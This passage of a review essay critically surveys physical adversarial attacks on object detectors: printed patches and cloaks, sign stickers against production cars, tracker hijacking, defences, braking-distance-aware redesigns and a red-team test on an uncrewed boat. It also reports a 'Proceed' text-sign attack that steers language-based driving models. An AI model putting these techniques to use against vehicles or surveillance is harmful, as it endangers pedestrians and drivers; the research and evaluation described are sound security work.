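The plain grey patch also lowered Faster R-CNN's AP by 32 points, more than half of the 61 points that the detector lost to the YOLOv2 pattern. Covering someone's torso makes them harder to detect, regardless of what is printed on the patch. On YOLOv2 itself, the grey patch accounts for less than a third of the AP loss. Measuring how much of an attack's effect comes from the pattern therefore requires a plain patch for comparison.

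On VOC photographs, a pattern trained to hide people also lowered AP for boats from 63.6 to 1.8 per cent, but a plain grey patch lowered it to 14.6 per cent. The program scales each patch to the object, so the patches covered much of each boat. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a small panel on a large hull would work.

### From poster to sweatshirt

For the physical tests, Wu and colleagues also measured success rates. They counted an attack as a success if the detector returned no box for the person, and as a partial success if the box covered less than half of the person. These rates aren't directly comparable with the AP scores above.

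The researchers printed ten patterns as posters and photographed each at 15 locations, from two distances and at two heights, for a total of 630 pictures including controls. The optimised posters hid people better than a white poster or the Seurat poster did, but less well than the same patterns had digitally. The pattern built to attack YOLOv2 again reduced average precision (AP) the most. It only slightly affected Faster R-CNN, however, whose AP it had cut by 61 points in the digital tests. FCOS was the most vulnerable detector, although none of the patterns had been built to attack it.

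Holding the YOLOv2 pattern upside down removed most of its advantage, even though the poster still covered the same area with the same colours. This suggests that the attack exploits something specific the detector has learned.

To find out why patches work less well when printed than in an image file, Wu and colleagues made "paper dolls", printed photographs of people on which they laid small printed patches before photographing the result. The dolls removed the differences between a large poster and a patch in an image file, but the patches worked only slightly better on them than as posters. Wu and colleagues concluded that most of the loss comes from the camera, through pixelation, compression and image processing. That is plausible, but the dolls were also printed, so the test can't separate the camera's effect from the printer's.

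Patches on clothing also have to work despite folds and changes of pose. Wu and colleagues put their patterns on shirts and photographed them at ten locations, from the front and back and at two distances, for a total of 360 photographs including controls. Sweatshirts with the YOLOv2 pattern succeeded against YOLOv2 about 50 per cent of the time and transferred poorly to other detectors. Each design appears in only 40 photographs, so a rate of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

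Wu and colleagues trained one pattern with simulated crumpling to prepare it for folds, but it did worse than the ordinary YOLOv2 pattern on both posters and shirts. They think the extra distortion made the optimisation harder, because this pattern was already weaker in digital tests. Larger patterns on the shirts worked better than smaller ones.

The detectors also ranked differently on shirts than on posters, so a poster test would have been a poor guide to which detector a shirt could fool. FCOS was the easiest to fool with a poster but resisted the shirts well, possibly because a patterned shirt looks more like the clothes in its training photographs.

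The shirts lowered AP more than one would expect from their success rates. When a detector found the wearer, it often returned several boxes around parts of the body instead of one around the whole. Such boxes sharply reduce AP, but a guard watching the screen would still know someone was there.

### Light and angle in one indoor scene

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) changed one condition at a time in a fixed indoor scene at Graz University of Technology, whereas many conditions changed between photographs in the cloak study. The scene contained a bottle, a cup, a plant in a vase, a spoon, a tennis racket and a picture of a person. They tested two patches from earlier research, printed on ordinary paper. The "global" patch can sit anywhere in the scene and is designed to suppress all detections by YOLOv3. The "local" patch has to overlap one object and is designed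 to hide it from YOLOv5.

The table shows YOLOv5's average confidence in three objects, each attacked with the local patch. In the brightness and angle tests, the patch was 7 cm wide on the person and bottle and 11 cm wide on the racket.

| Condition | Person | Bottle | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 4 cm patch | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| 7 cm patch | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
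| 11 cm patch | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Room at 6 lux | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Room at 15 lux | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Room at 61 lux | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Patch turned 60° to one side | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

A 4 cm patch had almost no effect on detection of the person, while a 7 cm patch lowered average confidence below the usual threshold of 0.25. To check that these results weren't simply due to covering the object, Schack and colleagues repeated the test with random noise of the same size and kept only the cases where confidence was at least 0.3 higher with the noise than with the patch.

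They describe the local patch as working relatively well at rotations of up to 30 degrees, but this overstates its effect on detection of the person. When they rotated it by 30 degrees in six directions, YOLOv5's average confidence in the person was between 0.37 and 0.52 in five of them, high enough for a detector at the usual threshold to report the person. The global patch still worked when tilted or turned away from the camera by up to about 40 degrees, but lost its effect when rotated by more than 20 degrees in its own plane.

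In digital tests, the global patch stopped suppressing detection of the tennis racket once the patch's edge was about 400 pixels from the racket's bounding box. The phrase "anywhere in the scene" therefore applies only to positions fairly close to the target.

Brightness produced the least consistent results. More light made the local patch better at hiding the person and worse at hiding the racket. The printed global patch stopped working when the picture was overexposed, because bright areas reached the maximum pixel value and lost their detail. The digital version worked equally well across the whole range of brightness. Schack and colleagues fixed the camera's exposure time, so a camera that adjusts its exposure automatically might have avoided some of the overexposure.

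Coloured light caused the largest measured gap between the printed and digital patches. Under one setting of a coloured lamp, YOLOv3 scored 40 per cent mAP with the printed global patch in view. Schack and colleagues then trained a small network to find the changes in hue, brightness, contrast and saturation that best turned an ordinary photograph of the scene into the lamplit one. With those changes applied digitally, the score was 14 per cent, so the digital test made the attack look far stronger than it was. They highlight this as a discrepancy of up to 64 per cent, but it comes from a single pair of images, and the network was trained on only 23. The general pattern is better supported. Across the full range of hues, the printed patch failed between about 200 and 300 degrees on the colour wheel (roughly blue to magenta), where the digital one kept working.

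There is also some doubt about what the global patch does. In *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors*, Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022) tested the method behind it digitally on YOLOv2, with the patch in a corner and nobody overlapping it. AP for people fell from 76.1 to 10.6 per cent, but it was 74.4 per cent when they ignored false boxes on the patch. The detector was still finding nearly everyone, and confident false detections on the patch caused the low score. Some of the fall in mAP at Graz may have the same cause, though false boxes can't explain why the racket's confidence dropped.

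Labarbarie and colleagues found another method that did hide people at a distance from the patch, lowering AP to 59.5 per cent even with the false boxes removed. But the effect almost vanished against a copy of YOLOv2 with different weights, which had an AP of 75.6. It also almost vanished when the patch was moved to the opposite corner, where AP was 75.9, compared with 80.0 for the same photographs without a patch. A patch on a wall that hides passing pedestrians would be more worrying than a shirt that hides its wearer, but these results suggest it is much harder to make.

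### Repeating a test without repeating the weather

Lighting changes between photographs of the same street, so two groups that print different patches can't easily tell whose is stronger. There are three common ways around this.

APRICOT is a shared dataset of 1,011 photographs showing 60 kinds of printed patch. Researchers can test new detectors on the same photographs, which already include the effects of real printing, lighting and cameras, but they can't move the patches or swap in new ones. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, also object that APRICOT doesn't sort its patches by the detector they target and covers too few kinds of attack. A new detector might do well on it only because the patches target other models.

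REAP renders patches realistically into existing street images, so a tester can put any new pattern into the same scenes and compare each result with the untouched original. But no camera photographs the patch, so the test's accuracy depends on the rendering. The Graz results under coloured light show that a digital match can be wrong even after it has been fitted to real photographs. Each image also has a fixed viewpoint, so the test can't measure how the attack changes as a car approaches.

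The third way is to simulate the whole scene. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compared 23 attacks on 48 detectors using CARLA, a driving simulator. The main comparison used 7,200 simulated images for each attack, covering ten kinds of weather, five distances, eight directions around the object and two camera heights. The simulation tested every attack under exactly the same conditions, which is impossible in a field test.

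Their attack success rate is the relative drop in recall. If a detector finds 80 per cent of vehicles normally and 60 per cent under attack, the rate is 25 per cent. False detections don't affect it. In the cloak study, the same term meant the share of attempts that succeeded.

Attacks on vehicles reduced the detectors' average recall by up to 50 per cent, and attacks on people reduced it by less than 20 per cent. The best vehicle attack, ACTIVE, had success rates above 70 per cent, while some others never reached 20 per cent. Most of the attacks on people, which included the cloak pattern, also stayed below 20 per cent. Lian and colleagues suggest that the vehicle attacks did better because they were designed in three dimensions, while most attacks on people are flat patches that work from a limited range of views. Recent YOLO versions, EfficientNet and RTMDet were the most robust, but detectors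 that scored high on clean images were not always robust.

Many attacks did worse than their original papers had reported. Lian and colleagues attribute this to newer detectors and more varied conditions. Some scores were probably also low because they included patterns designed for other tasks, such as attacks on aerial images or depth-estimation software.

CARLA simulations do not involve printing, real cloth or a physical camera, and the detectors were trained on photographs but tested on computer graphics. Lian and colleagues also ran every detector on clean simulated images, which shows whether it still works on computer graphics. The simulation is therefore useful for ranking attacks and finding which conditions weaken them, but less reliable for estimating how often a particular printed patch would work on a real street.

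### Defences that look for the patch

Many defences against patches try to find the patch and erase it before the detector processes the image. In a paper at the 2025 ICCV computer-vision conference, Zheng and colleagues tested nine empirical defences broadly of this kind and two with mathematical guarantees. They used 13 attacks on 11 detectors to make 94 patches, and pasted them into 94,000 images. The table shows AP for people, in per cent, for some of the defences in the digital test.

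| Defence | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | n/a |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 |

The three best defences are almost tied on average, but NutNet leads by nine points in the worst case, which is what an attacker who can choose the patch will aim for. They also differ in speed. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, NutNet took 71 milliseconds, and SAC, the fastest, took 44 milliseconds, which is still slightly too slow for video at 25 frames a second.

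NAPGuard was the best at locating patches, but NutNet protected the detector better despite being only average at locating them. Developers often report how accurately a defence finds patches, but Zheng and colleagues argue that they should report how well the detector works once the defence has been applied.

Zheng and colleagues found that defences improved AP by only a few points against two attacks that use natural-looking patches, such as a picture of a dog, compared with 30 to 40 points for the best defences against conspicuous patches. Natural-looking patches are supposed to be especially hard to defend against, but these had also done much less damage to start with. With no defence, AP was 73.5 per cent under one of them and 33.9 per cent under AdvPatch, an older and more conspicuous attack. With the NutNet defence, AP rose to 80.5 and 72.3 per cent respectively, so AdvPatch was still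 more harmful.

A more serious weakness is that some defences fail on patches unlike those they were trained on. With SAC, AP was 4.2 per cent against patches made with the cloak method. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their own collection, whose training set had no cloak patches, AP rose to 71.3 per cent. Another defence, Adyolo, improved only from 18.3 to 22.4 per cent in the same test.

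Zheng and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the patch to bypass it. SAC was easy to bypass, but PAD resisted the attacks well. They attribute this to PAD's large segmentation model, which makes useful gradients hard to obtain. Like the CIFAR-10 defences that only obstructed gradient-based attacks, PAD might do worse against an attacker who doesn't need gradients.

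The guarantees of the two defences that have them depend on assumptions about the number and size of patches. In a test with one patch on YOLOv3, these defences raised AP from 32.2 to about 69 per cent, while NutNet raised it to 87.4 per cent. However, NutNet offers no guarantee against a patch designed to beat it.

The physical test was much smaller. Zheng and colleagues printed 30 kinds of patch and took 540 frames with a phone at three distances, five light levels and a wide range of angles. The attacks weakened in brighter light and with distance. AP for people rose from about 60 per cent close to the camera to 85 per cent at 9 metres. The defences did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera, where AP was 30 to 50 per cent lower than at other angles.

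Most defences that worked well in digital tests also worked on the printed patches. The exception was PAD, which found the patches but often misclassified people as patches too, and several defences that had scored lower in the digital tests overtook it. For a boat or car, that error could be worse than the attack, because the defence would erase people from the image.

### Transferable patches in 2026

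In April 2026, two groups at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China published patches that they say work on detectors other than the ones used to make them. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, optimised a patch called TriPatch to simultaneously lower the detector's confidence, move its boxes off the person, and disrupt non-maximum suppression.

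TriPatch's digital results are strong. Yan and colleagues count whatever the detector finds in a clean image as correct, so mAP before an attack is 100 per cent by definition. On a standard set of pedestrian photographs, TriPatch reduced it to between 0.9 per cent on YOLOv2 and 28.4 per cent on Faster R-CNN. AdvPatch, from 2019, reduced it to 5.7 and 39.4 per cent on the same detectors. These figures come from patches trained on the detector under attack, although Yan and colleagues describe their attacker as having no knowledge of the model's internals.

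When patches trained on one detector were tested on another, mAP on these photographs stayed below 45 per cent for every pair, which supports the claim of transfer in general. However, the paper's text and the headings of its main table are inconsistent about which detector was used for training and which was the target, so it is unclear which patches transfer best. The comparison also includes no plain grey patch, and the cloak study showed how much of the effect such a patch can account for.

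In the physical test, Yan and colleagues printed a patch 24 centimetres square and ran 20 trials at each of nine combinations of distance and angle. They charted the success rates and describe them as high throughout, and highest at 1 to 1.5 metres with the person facing the camera. The longest distance they tried was 1.5 metres, half the shortest in Zheng and colleagues' test. The patch would have to be 1.6 metres wide to fill as much of the picture at 10 metres as it does at 1.5 metres. The trials are relevant to a camera at a doorway but give little indication of what would happen on a road.

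Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimised a patch called AdvAD against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, then also tested it on SSD, so only the SSD result measures transfer to a detector not used in the optimisation. On COCO photographs, SSD scored 32.1 per cent mAP with AdvAD, 37.5 with AdvPatch and 52.1 with a plain white patch. AdvAD lowered mAP by 20 points more than the white patch, but by only about 5 more than AdvPatch.

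Zhu and colleagues credit part of this to continually adjusting the weight given to each of the two detectors during optimisation. Their results give little support for this, since removing the adjustment changed mAP by 0.4 points or less on every detector. In the cloak study, optimising against two detectors produced a weaker patch than using YOLOv2 alone. The benefit of combining detectors may depend on which ones the attacker chooses.

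Their physical evidence consists of example pictures of printed photographs that already contained the patch, and of printed patches on vehicles and people, indoors and outdoors. They describe the success rates as consistently high but don't report the rates or the number of trials, so the pictures show that the patch can work after printing, but not how often.

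## Traffic-sign recognition in production cars

The driver-assistance systems in many cars now on sale use a camera to read stop signs and speed limits. Outsiders generally can't inspect the models inside these cars, so most researchers have tested their attacks on models they could download. An early exception was *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), which reports that printed speed-limit signs consistently fooled the sign recognition of a commercial car, in an attack that used no access to the system's internals.

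Ningfei Wang, Alfred Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine ran a much broader test and presented it in early 2025 at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). They tried three representative attacks from the research literature on top-selling consumer cars, using printed stickers with swirling, multicoloured patterns. The stickers kept some of the cars from detecting real signs and made others detect signs that weren't there. But overall, the attacks succeeded much less often than the team had expected from published results on research models.

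One likely reason is that the attacks transfer poorly. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* that attacks optimised pixel by pixel fit the model they were built on too closely to work well on commercial systems. This preprint shares two authors with the production-car study.

UC Irvine's public announcement (2025) gave a more alarming picture. The university didn't mention the low overall success rate, and quoted Chen on Waymo's robotaxis and on vulnerabilities that become "a matter of life and death". It also presented the work as the first demonstration that stickers on signs can confuse self-driving vehicles, although the 2019 paper had already claimed success on a commercial car. Its narrower claim that the work was the first large-scale evaluation of sign recognition in top-selling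 brands is easier to defend. UC Irvine did not identify the brands or report that any manufacturer had changed its software in response.

### Signs the car has already seen

The production-car study suggests another reason for the low success rates. Commercial sign-recognition systems commonly remember a sign and its location once they have recognised it, so a later miss doesn't remove the sign. The team calls this spatial memorisation and considers it one potentially major factor, but not a proven cause.

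Research papers usually report the share of video frames in which an attack worked. That number can be badly misleading for a car that keeps detected signs in memory. The team therefore designed new success measures that model the effect of memory mathematically, and used them to re-examine earlier attacks. Some of the results contradicted claims in the papers that introduced those attacks.

A simplified calculation shows why memory matters so much. Suppose the camera takes $n$ frames of a sign during an approach, and the system remembers any sign it recognises even once. If the attack hides a real sign in frame $i$ with probability $h_i$, and makes the system see a phantom sign with probability $a_i$, and the frames are independent, then

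$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} h_i, \qquad P(\text{phantom is remembered}) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - a_i)$$

Suppose an approach lasts 20 independent frames and the system remembers a sign after one detection. An attack that hides the sign in 90 per cent of frames then hides it for the whole approach only 12 per cent of the time, while a phantom attack that works in 10 per cent of frames puts a false sign into memory 88 per cent of the time. In real driving, neighbouring frames look alike, and a system may require several detections before it remembers a sign. Either factor would make both figures less extreme. The pattern is still consistent with the team's findings. According to UC Irvine, Ningfei Wang said that memory makes hiding a sign harder and spoofing a stop sign "much easier than we expected".

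### From missed frames to a missed stop

Driving software that follows moving objects has a similar filter, the tracker, between the detector and the planner (the program that decides when to steer and brake). *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual design. The tracker starts a track only after the detector has found an object in $H$ frames in a row, which filters out brief false detections. In every later frame, it predicts where the object should be and looks for a detected box that overlaps the prediction. If it finds none, it continues the track using the prediction alone, and deletes the track only after $R$ frames without a match.

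The planner also has to receive the stop-sign detection by the time the car must start braking, so misses long before that point may not matter.

In an invented example, a car approaches a stop sign at 15 metres a second, about 34 miles an hour. Its camera takes 30 frames a second, so the car moves half a metre per frame. The tracker starts a track after three consecutive detections and deletes it after ten consecutive misses. The planner starts braking 20 metres from the stop line if it has a track of the sign by then, and otherwise as soon as it gets one. Full braking stops the car in just under 19 metres. The table compares three attacks over the 100 frames between 60 and 10 metres from the line.

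| Frames in which the attack hides the sign | Success rate per frame | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every fifth frame | 20% | The tracker keeps the sign throughout and the car stops |
| 20 in a row, from 27.5 to 18 metres | 20% | The tracker drops the sign at 23 metres and regains it at 16.5; the car crosses the line at about 5 metres a second |
| 60 in a row, from 59.5 to 30 metres | 60% | The tracker has the sign by 28.5 metres and the car stops |

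The first two attacks have the same success rate per frame, but only one of them makes the car run the sign. The attack with three times that rate does not make the car run the sign, because it stops working while the car still has room to brake. If each frame instead had an independent 20 per cent chance of a miss, the chance of ten misses in a row from any given frame would be about one in ten million. To predict what a car will do, an evaluator therefore needs to know how many misses there are, where they fall and how long they last.

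### Attacks aimed at the tracker

Jia and colleagues used recommended settings of $H = 6$ and $R = 60$ for a camera running at 30 frames a second. With these settings, an attack that only hides an object must fool the detector for 60 frames in a row, or two seconds. They describe this as a required success rate of over 98 per cent, which no published attack had reached. That percentage is imprecise, because an attack with an independent 98 per cent chance of success in each frame would fool the detector for a given run of 60 frames only about 30 per cent of the time. An attack with a lower average rate could still succeed if it hid the object for 60 consecutive frames at the right distance.

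They then showed that a tracker's error correction can be attacked. In their "tracker hijacking" attack, a patch on a vehicle removes the vehicle's true box and creates a similar box shifted slightly to one side. The shift is small enough that the tracker matches the false box to the same vehicle, updates the vehicle's estimated velocity, and predicts that it will keep moving in the direction of the shift. When the attack stops and the true box returns, it may be too far from the predicted position to match. The tracker then keeps the false track for up to $R$ frames and does not track the real vehicle until it has been detected for another $H$ frames.

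Jia and colleagues tested this attack on 20 driving clips with YOLOv3 as the detector. In ten clips, they tried to make a parked car appear to move into the road, and in the other ten, they tried to make a car in front appear to move out of the way. The attack needed two to three frames on average. With three attacked frames, it succeeded nearly every time, while an ordinary hiding attack succeeded at most 25 per cent of the time.

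A larger $R$ protects the car against hiding attacks, but it also makes a hijacked track last longer. With $R = 60$, a parked car that seems to cut in could stay in the car's path for two seconds, which might cause an emergency stop. The opposite case, in which the car in front goes missing, looks less serious because it lasts only 0.2 seconds with these settings. All the tests were digital, and "success" meant that the tracker could no longer match the real vehicle to its old track. They included no planner or brakes, so they show that tracking can be attacked with little effort but not how often a crash would follow.

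### Stop signs in a full driving simulation

Two years before the production-car study, Ningfei Wang, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined whether published stop-sign attacks would make a car run the sign, in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*. They tested five pairings of three attack methods and four detectors. One method was RP2, the stickers that Eykholt and colleagues had built for YOLOv2. Wang and colleagues' version hid the sign in 61.0 per cent of frames in the original outdoor setup, close to the published 63.5 per cent.

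The researchers printed full-size signs, stood them at the roadside and filmed them with a phone at distances from 45 metres down to 4, which gave a detection rate for each stretch of about 5 metres. They then drove a simulated car past a simulated sign and randomly dropped detections of the sign to match the rate measured at each distance. The car had a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and a speed controller of the type used in OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. It made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour.

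None of the attacks caused a violation, although their success rates on the detectors alone ranged from 5.2 to 71.2 per cent. Each time, the tracker was already following the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance. At 30 miles an hour that distance is about 15 metres, and YOLOv3 still detected one of the attacked signs in 90.4 per cent of frames at 15 to 20 metres.

The contrast between 71.2 per cent and zero has become the paper's best-known result. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), for example, gives it as a central reason for testing attacks on hardware in a closed loop, where the car's own movement changes what the camera sees next. But the 71.2 per cent is a poor measure of the attack, because it is a simple average of nine distance ranges for RP2 on YOLOv2, and YOLOv2 never found even the unaltered sign from beyond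 20 metres. Scored the same way, an ordinary stop sign would have a "success rate" of about 66 per cent. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 found the stickered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. RP2 was therefore already weak against YOLOv2 before any tracking was applied.

The finding of no violations also depends on how hard the car brakes. For an attack on YOLOv5 at 35 miles an hour, Wang and colleagues repeated the runs with several tracker settings and two levels of braking. With hard braking, at 6 metres per second squared, the attack again caused no violations. With gentler braking, at 3.4 metres per second squared, it caused violations in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50 per cent with those of Autoware.AI, another driving system. This is because gentler braking increases the stopping distance from about 20 metres to 36, and the attack hid the sign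 in at least 96 per cent of frames at 30 metres or more.

Dropping detections at random may also have made the attacks look weaker. Glare or a particular viewing angle can make a detector miss a sign in many consecutive frames, which causes a tracker to delete it. Random misses within each 5-metre stretch are closer to the first row of the invented example than to the second.

### Attacks designed around braking distance

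Wang and colleagues traced the failure to how earlier attackers had used expectation over transformation. Those attackers had sampled the sign's size in the picture evenly across a range, but a car doesn't see all sizes equally often. An object of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears with size $s = Lf/D$, where $f$ is the camera's focal length. At a constant speed $v$ and $\eta$ frames a second, the number of frames per unit of size is

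$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta L f}{v s^2}$$

A traffic sign looks small for most of a car's approach. The camera takes twice as many frames while the sign grows from 30 to 60 pixels as it does while the sign grows from 60 to 120. To match this, Wang and colleagues sampled each sign size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/s^2$.

They also made the optimisation easier by restricting the range of distances. They left out points closer than the minimum braking distance, where hiding the sign no longer matters, and points beyond the detector's normal reach, where it would not detect the sign anyway. In a simulated test of RP2, sampling sign sizes from 30 to 100 pixels gave an average success rate of 70.5 per cent, against 51.9 per cent when the range extended to 416 pixels.

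The next table gives violation rates as percentages, each based on ten runs. Wang and colleagues left out speeds at which the car sometimes ran the sign even when it was unaltered.

| Attack and detector | Speed (mph) | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 | 0 | 100 |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 | 0 | 40 |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 | 0 | 10 |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 | 0 | 80 |
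| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 | 0 | 100 |

The redesigned FTE attack on YOLOv5 had an average success rate of 62.3 per cent on the detector alone, lower than the original RP2's 71.2 per cent, yet it made the car run the sign in every test at 35 miles an hour. It did much worse at 25 miles an hour, where the car can brake later and the detector receives closer images of the sign. The success rate at that speed was 10 per cent, achieved by a version with an extra term that made the pattern smoother.

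The tracker and planner therefore protect a car much less against an attacker who designs for them than against one who ignores them. The protection also varies with the object. Wang and colleagues tested a published T-shirt attack, which hides pedestrians, in the same simulation. The original attack led to collisions in about 47 per cent of runs, and their version raised this to 82 per cent. They give no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, and they added the patches to the video digitally, so the 47 per cent may overstate the effect of a printed shirt. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the stop-sign result applies to pedestrians.

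These rates don't transfer directly to a production car either, because the simulated car had a tracker but no lasting memory of signs. If it had remembered any sign it detected once, the redesigned attack on YOLOv5 would have had to hide the sign in every frame. At 35 miles an hour and 20 frames a second, the car would capture about six frames between 25 and 20 metres. The attack hid the sign in 93.4 per cent of frames at that range, and in slightly more farther out. If the frames were independent, the sign would stay undetected up to the braking point roughly 63 per cent of the time. On this rough estimate, memory would weaken the attack considerably without defeating it.

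*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that generates new variants of a detector from random noise while the car is driving, so an attacker can't know in advance which ones a patch has to fool. Running ten variants all the time cut the speed on a vehicle computer from 66.9 frames a second to 5.4. A faster mode runs one detector and calls up the others only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. The researchers report that in simulation this was fast enough for the car to stop safely at a stop sign carrying adversarial patches. But an attack that hid the sign from the moment it came into range would not trigger the other detectors, because the sign would never have been tracked, and the redesigned attacks come close to doing that.

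### Phantom signs and the tests since 2025

An attack that makes a car detect a sign that isn't there may need to work only briefly, while one that hides a real sign has to keep working. Ma and colleagues exploit this difference with DiffSign, which uses a text-to-image model to produce patterns that look like logos or graffiti to a person but that a sign-recognition system classifies as a particular sign. An attacker could put the pattern on a billboard, the back of a vehicle or a T-shirt, without touching a real sign.

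Ma and colleagues tested DiffSign on the sign recognition of two leading car brands, using two types of sign, and reported a 97 per cent success rate. In their wider physical tests, the rate averaged 83.3 per cent across different distances, angles and lighting. The production-car study found far lower rates for older attacks. The two results don't conflict, because DiffSign is a newer method and only creates phantoms, the kind of attack that sign memory appears to help.

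The evidence for dangerous driving is weaker than the evidence for misread signs. DiffSign caused unneeded emergency stops in every attempt, but in a simulator, not in the two cars. The effect of a false speed limit on a real car depends on whether the car changes speed by itself or only shows the limit to the driver. Other groups also need to check the findings, since Chen co-authored the tracker-hijacking, simulation, production-car and DiffSign studies.

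Attacks published in 2026 have moved towards targeting the whole driving system, though they were tested in simulators and on model cars. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a vehicle drives ahead of the victim and displays prepared patches chosen to steer the victim along a different route. The attacking vehicle estimates the victim's behaviour from its own GPS position and adjusts its position and the patch accordingly, so an early failure need not end the attack as it would with a fixed sticker. In simulation, the method took the victim to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. It also worked on a DonkeyCar, a small self-driving model car.

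A team at the University of California, Santa Cruz used written instructions on signs to exploit driving models that base their decisions partly on text. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, reports that a sign with the word "Proceed" could direct such a model through a crosswalk with pedestrians on it. The sign worked with yellow text on a darker green background but not with black text on neon green. The team tested the attack in simulations and on a miniature car. Ismail thinks it is not necessarily a danger to vehicles now on the road, but that carmakers adopting such models would be wise to prepare for it.

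## A red-team test of an uncrewed boat at Plymouth

Far fewer researchers have tested attacks on boats than on cars. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023) of the University of Plymouth thought that much of the existing work was a poor guide to what would happen at sea. They observed that many attacks target image classification instead of object detection and are "applied to low-resolution pixelated images". They also repeated a warning from their earlier paper with David Walker, on maritime test cases, that attacks and defences often behave differently in a laboratory than in a complex, changing environment.

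They therefore attacked the software of a working boat, testing at sea where they could. Some results come from those tests and others from edited images, and the two support different conclusions.

### The boat's stopping rule

The boat, Bauza, belongs to the Royal Navy and is on long-term loan to the university. It is 4.75 metres long, weighs about 1.4 tonnes and cruises at 3 knots, according to the University of Plymouth's refit specification, *Uncrewed Surface Vessel (USV) Bauza*.

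An operator ashore normally controls Bauza over a satellite link. If the link fails, a program called the dropout protection module takes over. It checks video from the front camera using a YOLOv8 detector trained on marine images. The boat continues its mission unless the detector finds an object, in which case it stops travelling and waits for the operator to reconnect.

Under this rule, a relabelling attack is useless because every class of object gets the same response. A phantom object could stop the boat for as long as the link is down. A hiding attack has to remove every detection in view, which was the strictest definition of success in the harbour example from the first section. The attack in that example hid the motorboat, but Bauza would still have stopped because the detector reported a ferry.

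Bauza's low speed also makes hiding attacks harder. At 3 knots it needs about 65 seconds to reach a moored boat 100 metres away. At 60 frames a second, the rate Walter and colleagues mention, the camera would record about 3,900 frames in that time. They don't state how many detections it takes to stop the boat. If one is enough, a phantom has to appear in only one frame, but a hiding attack has to work in nearly every frame until Bauza is too close to stop.

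Under the refit specification, the operator's chart was to show radar data and the positions that other ships report by AIS, but the module used neither. While the link is working, the operator also sees the camera picture with the detector's boxes and scores. If an attack removes a box, the vessel is still visible on the screen, so a hiding attack is most dangerous when the link drops out.

Running a boat of this weight on a sabotaged model in a busy port would have been unsafe, so for risky tests the team installed the same software on a much smaller boat, Yellow Tin, and took precautions such as keeping manual control of the throttle. The detector was identical, but a smaller boat probably carries its camera lower and rolls more, so its view of another vessel may differ from Bauza's.

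### The RED-AI checklist

The framework in the paper's title, RED-AI, is a checklist for people who test an AI system by attacking it. It resembles a penetration test, the standard exercise in which hired testers try to break into a computer network, and has five stages:

- Agree with the owner what the testers may do and how they will disclose weaknesses.
- Gather information about the system and work out which threats are plausible.
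- Carry out attacks, then judge how likely and how harmful each would be in practice.
- Report the weaknesses and suggest remedies.
- Retest after the repairs, and again as new attacks appear.

The team found several weaknesses during the information stage, before any attack. The detector had no defences against adversarial inputs, and the software didn't clean or check incoming images. The module had no second type of sensor to fall back on. The team also found no policy or risk assessment covering this kind of attack.

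Walter and colleagues also considered what an outsider could learn about the model. During a dropout, nobody can read the detector's scores without physical access to the boat's computer. But the boat stops when the detector finds an object, so someone watching it gets one yes-or-no answer per encounter, whereas a black-box attack usually needs thousands of scores. The team judged that stealing the model by watching the boat was unlikely to work, and did not test it. They thought the most plausible reason to steal it would be to build other attacks using the copy.

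Walter and colleagues say they didn't need to examine every attack rigorously because the paper's purpose was to demonstrate the checklist. They published highlights and kept the full report and data confidential. The table lists the attacks they carried out.

| Attack | Where the team applied it | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Change one pixel | Image file | Less effective than on small-image classifiers |
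| Change 50 pixels | Image file | "Limited success" |
| Change the whole image | Image file | One boat's confidence fell from 0.82 to below 0.3 |
| Adversarial patch | Image file | One vessel, first detected at 0.57, disappeared |
| Printed pattern, with a model trained on tampered data | At sea | The boat hit a vessel that its detector no longer reported |

Walter and colleagues do not report a success rate or number of attempts for any of these attacks, so the examples show that most of the attacks can succeed, but not how often. All the examples involve the same detector.

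### Few pixels and many

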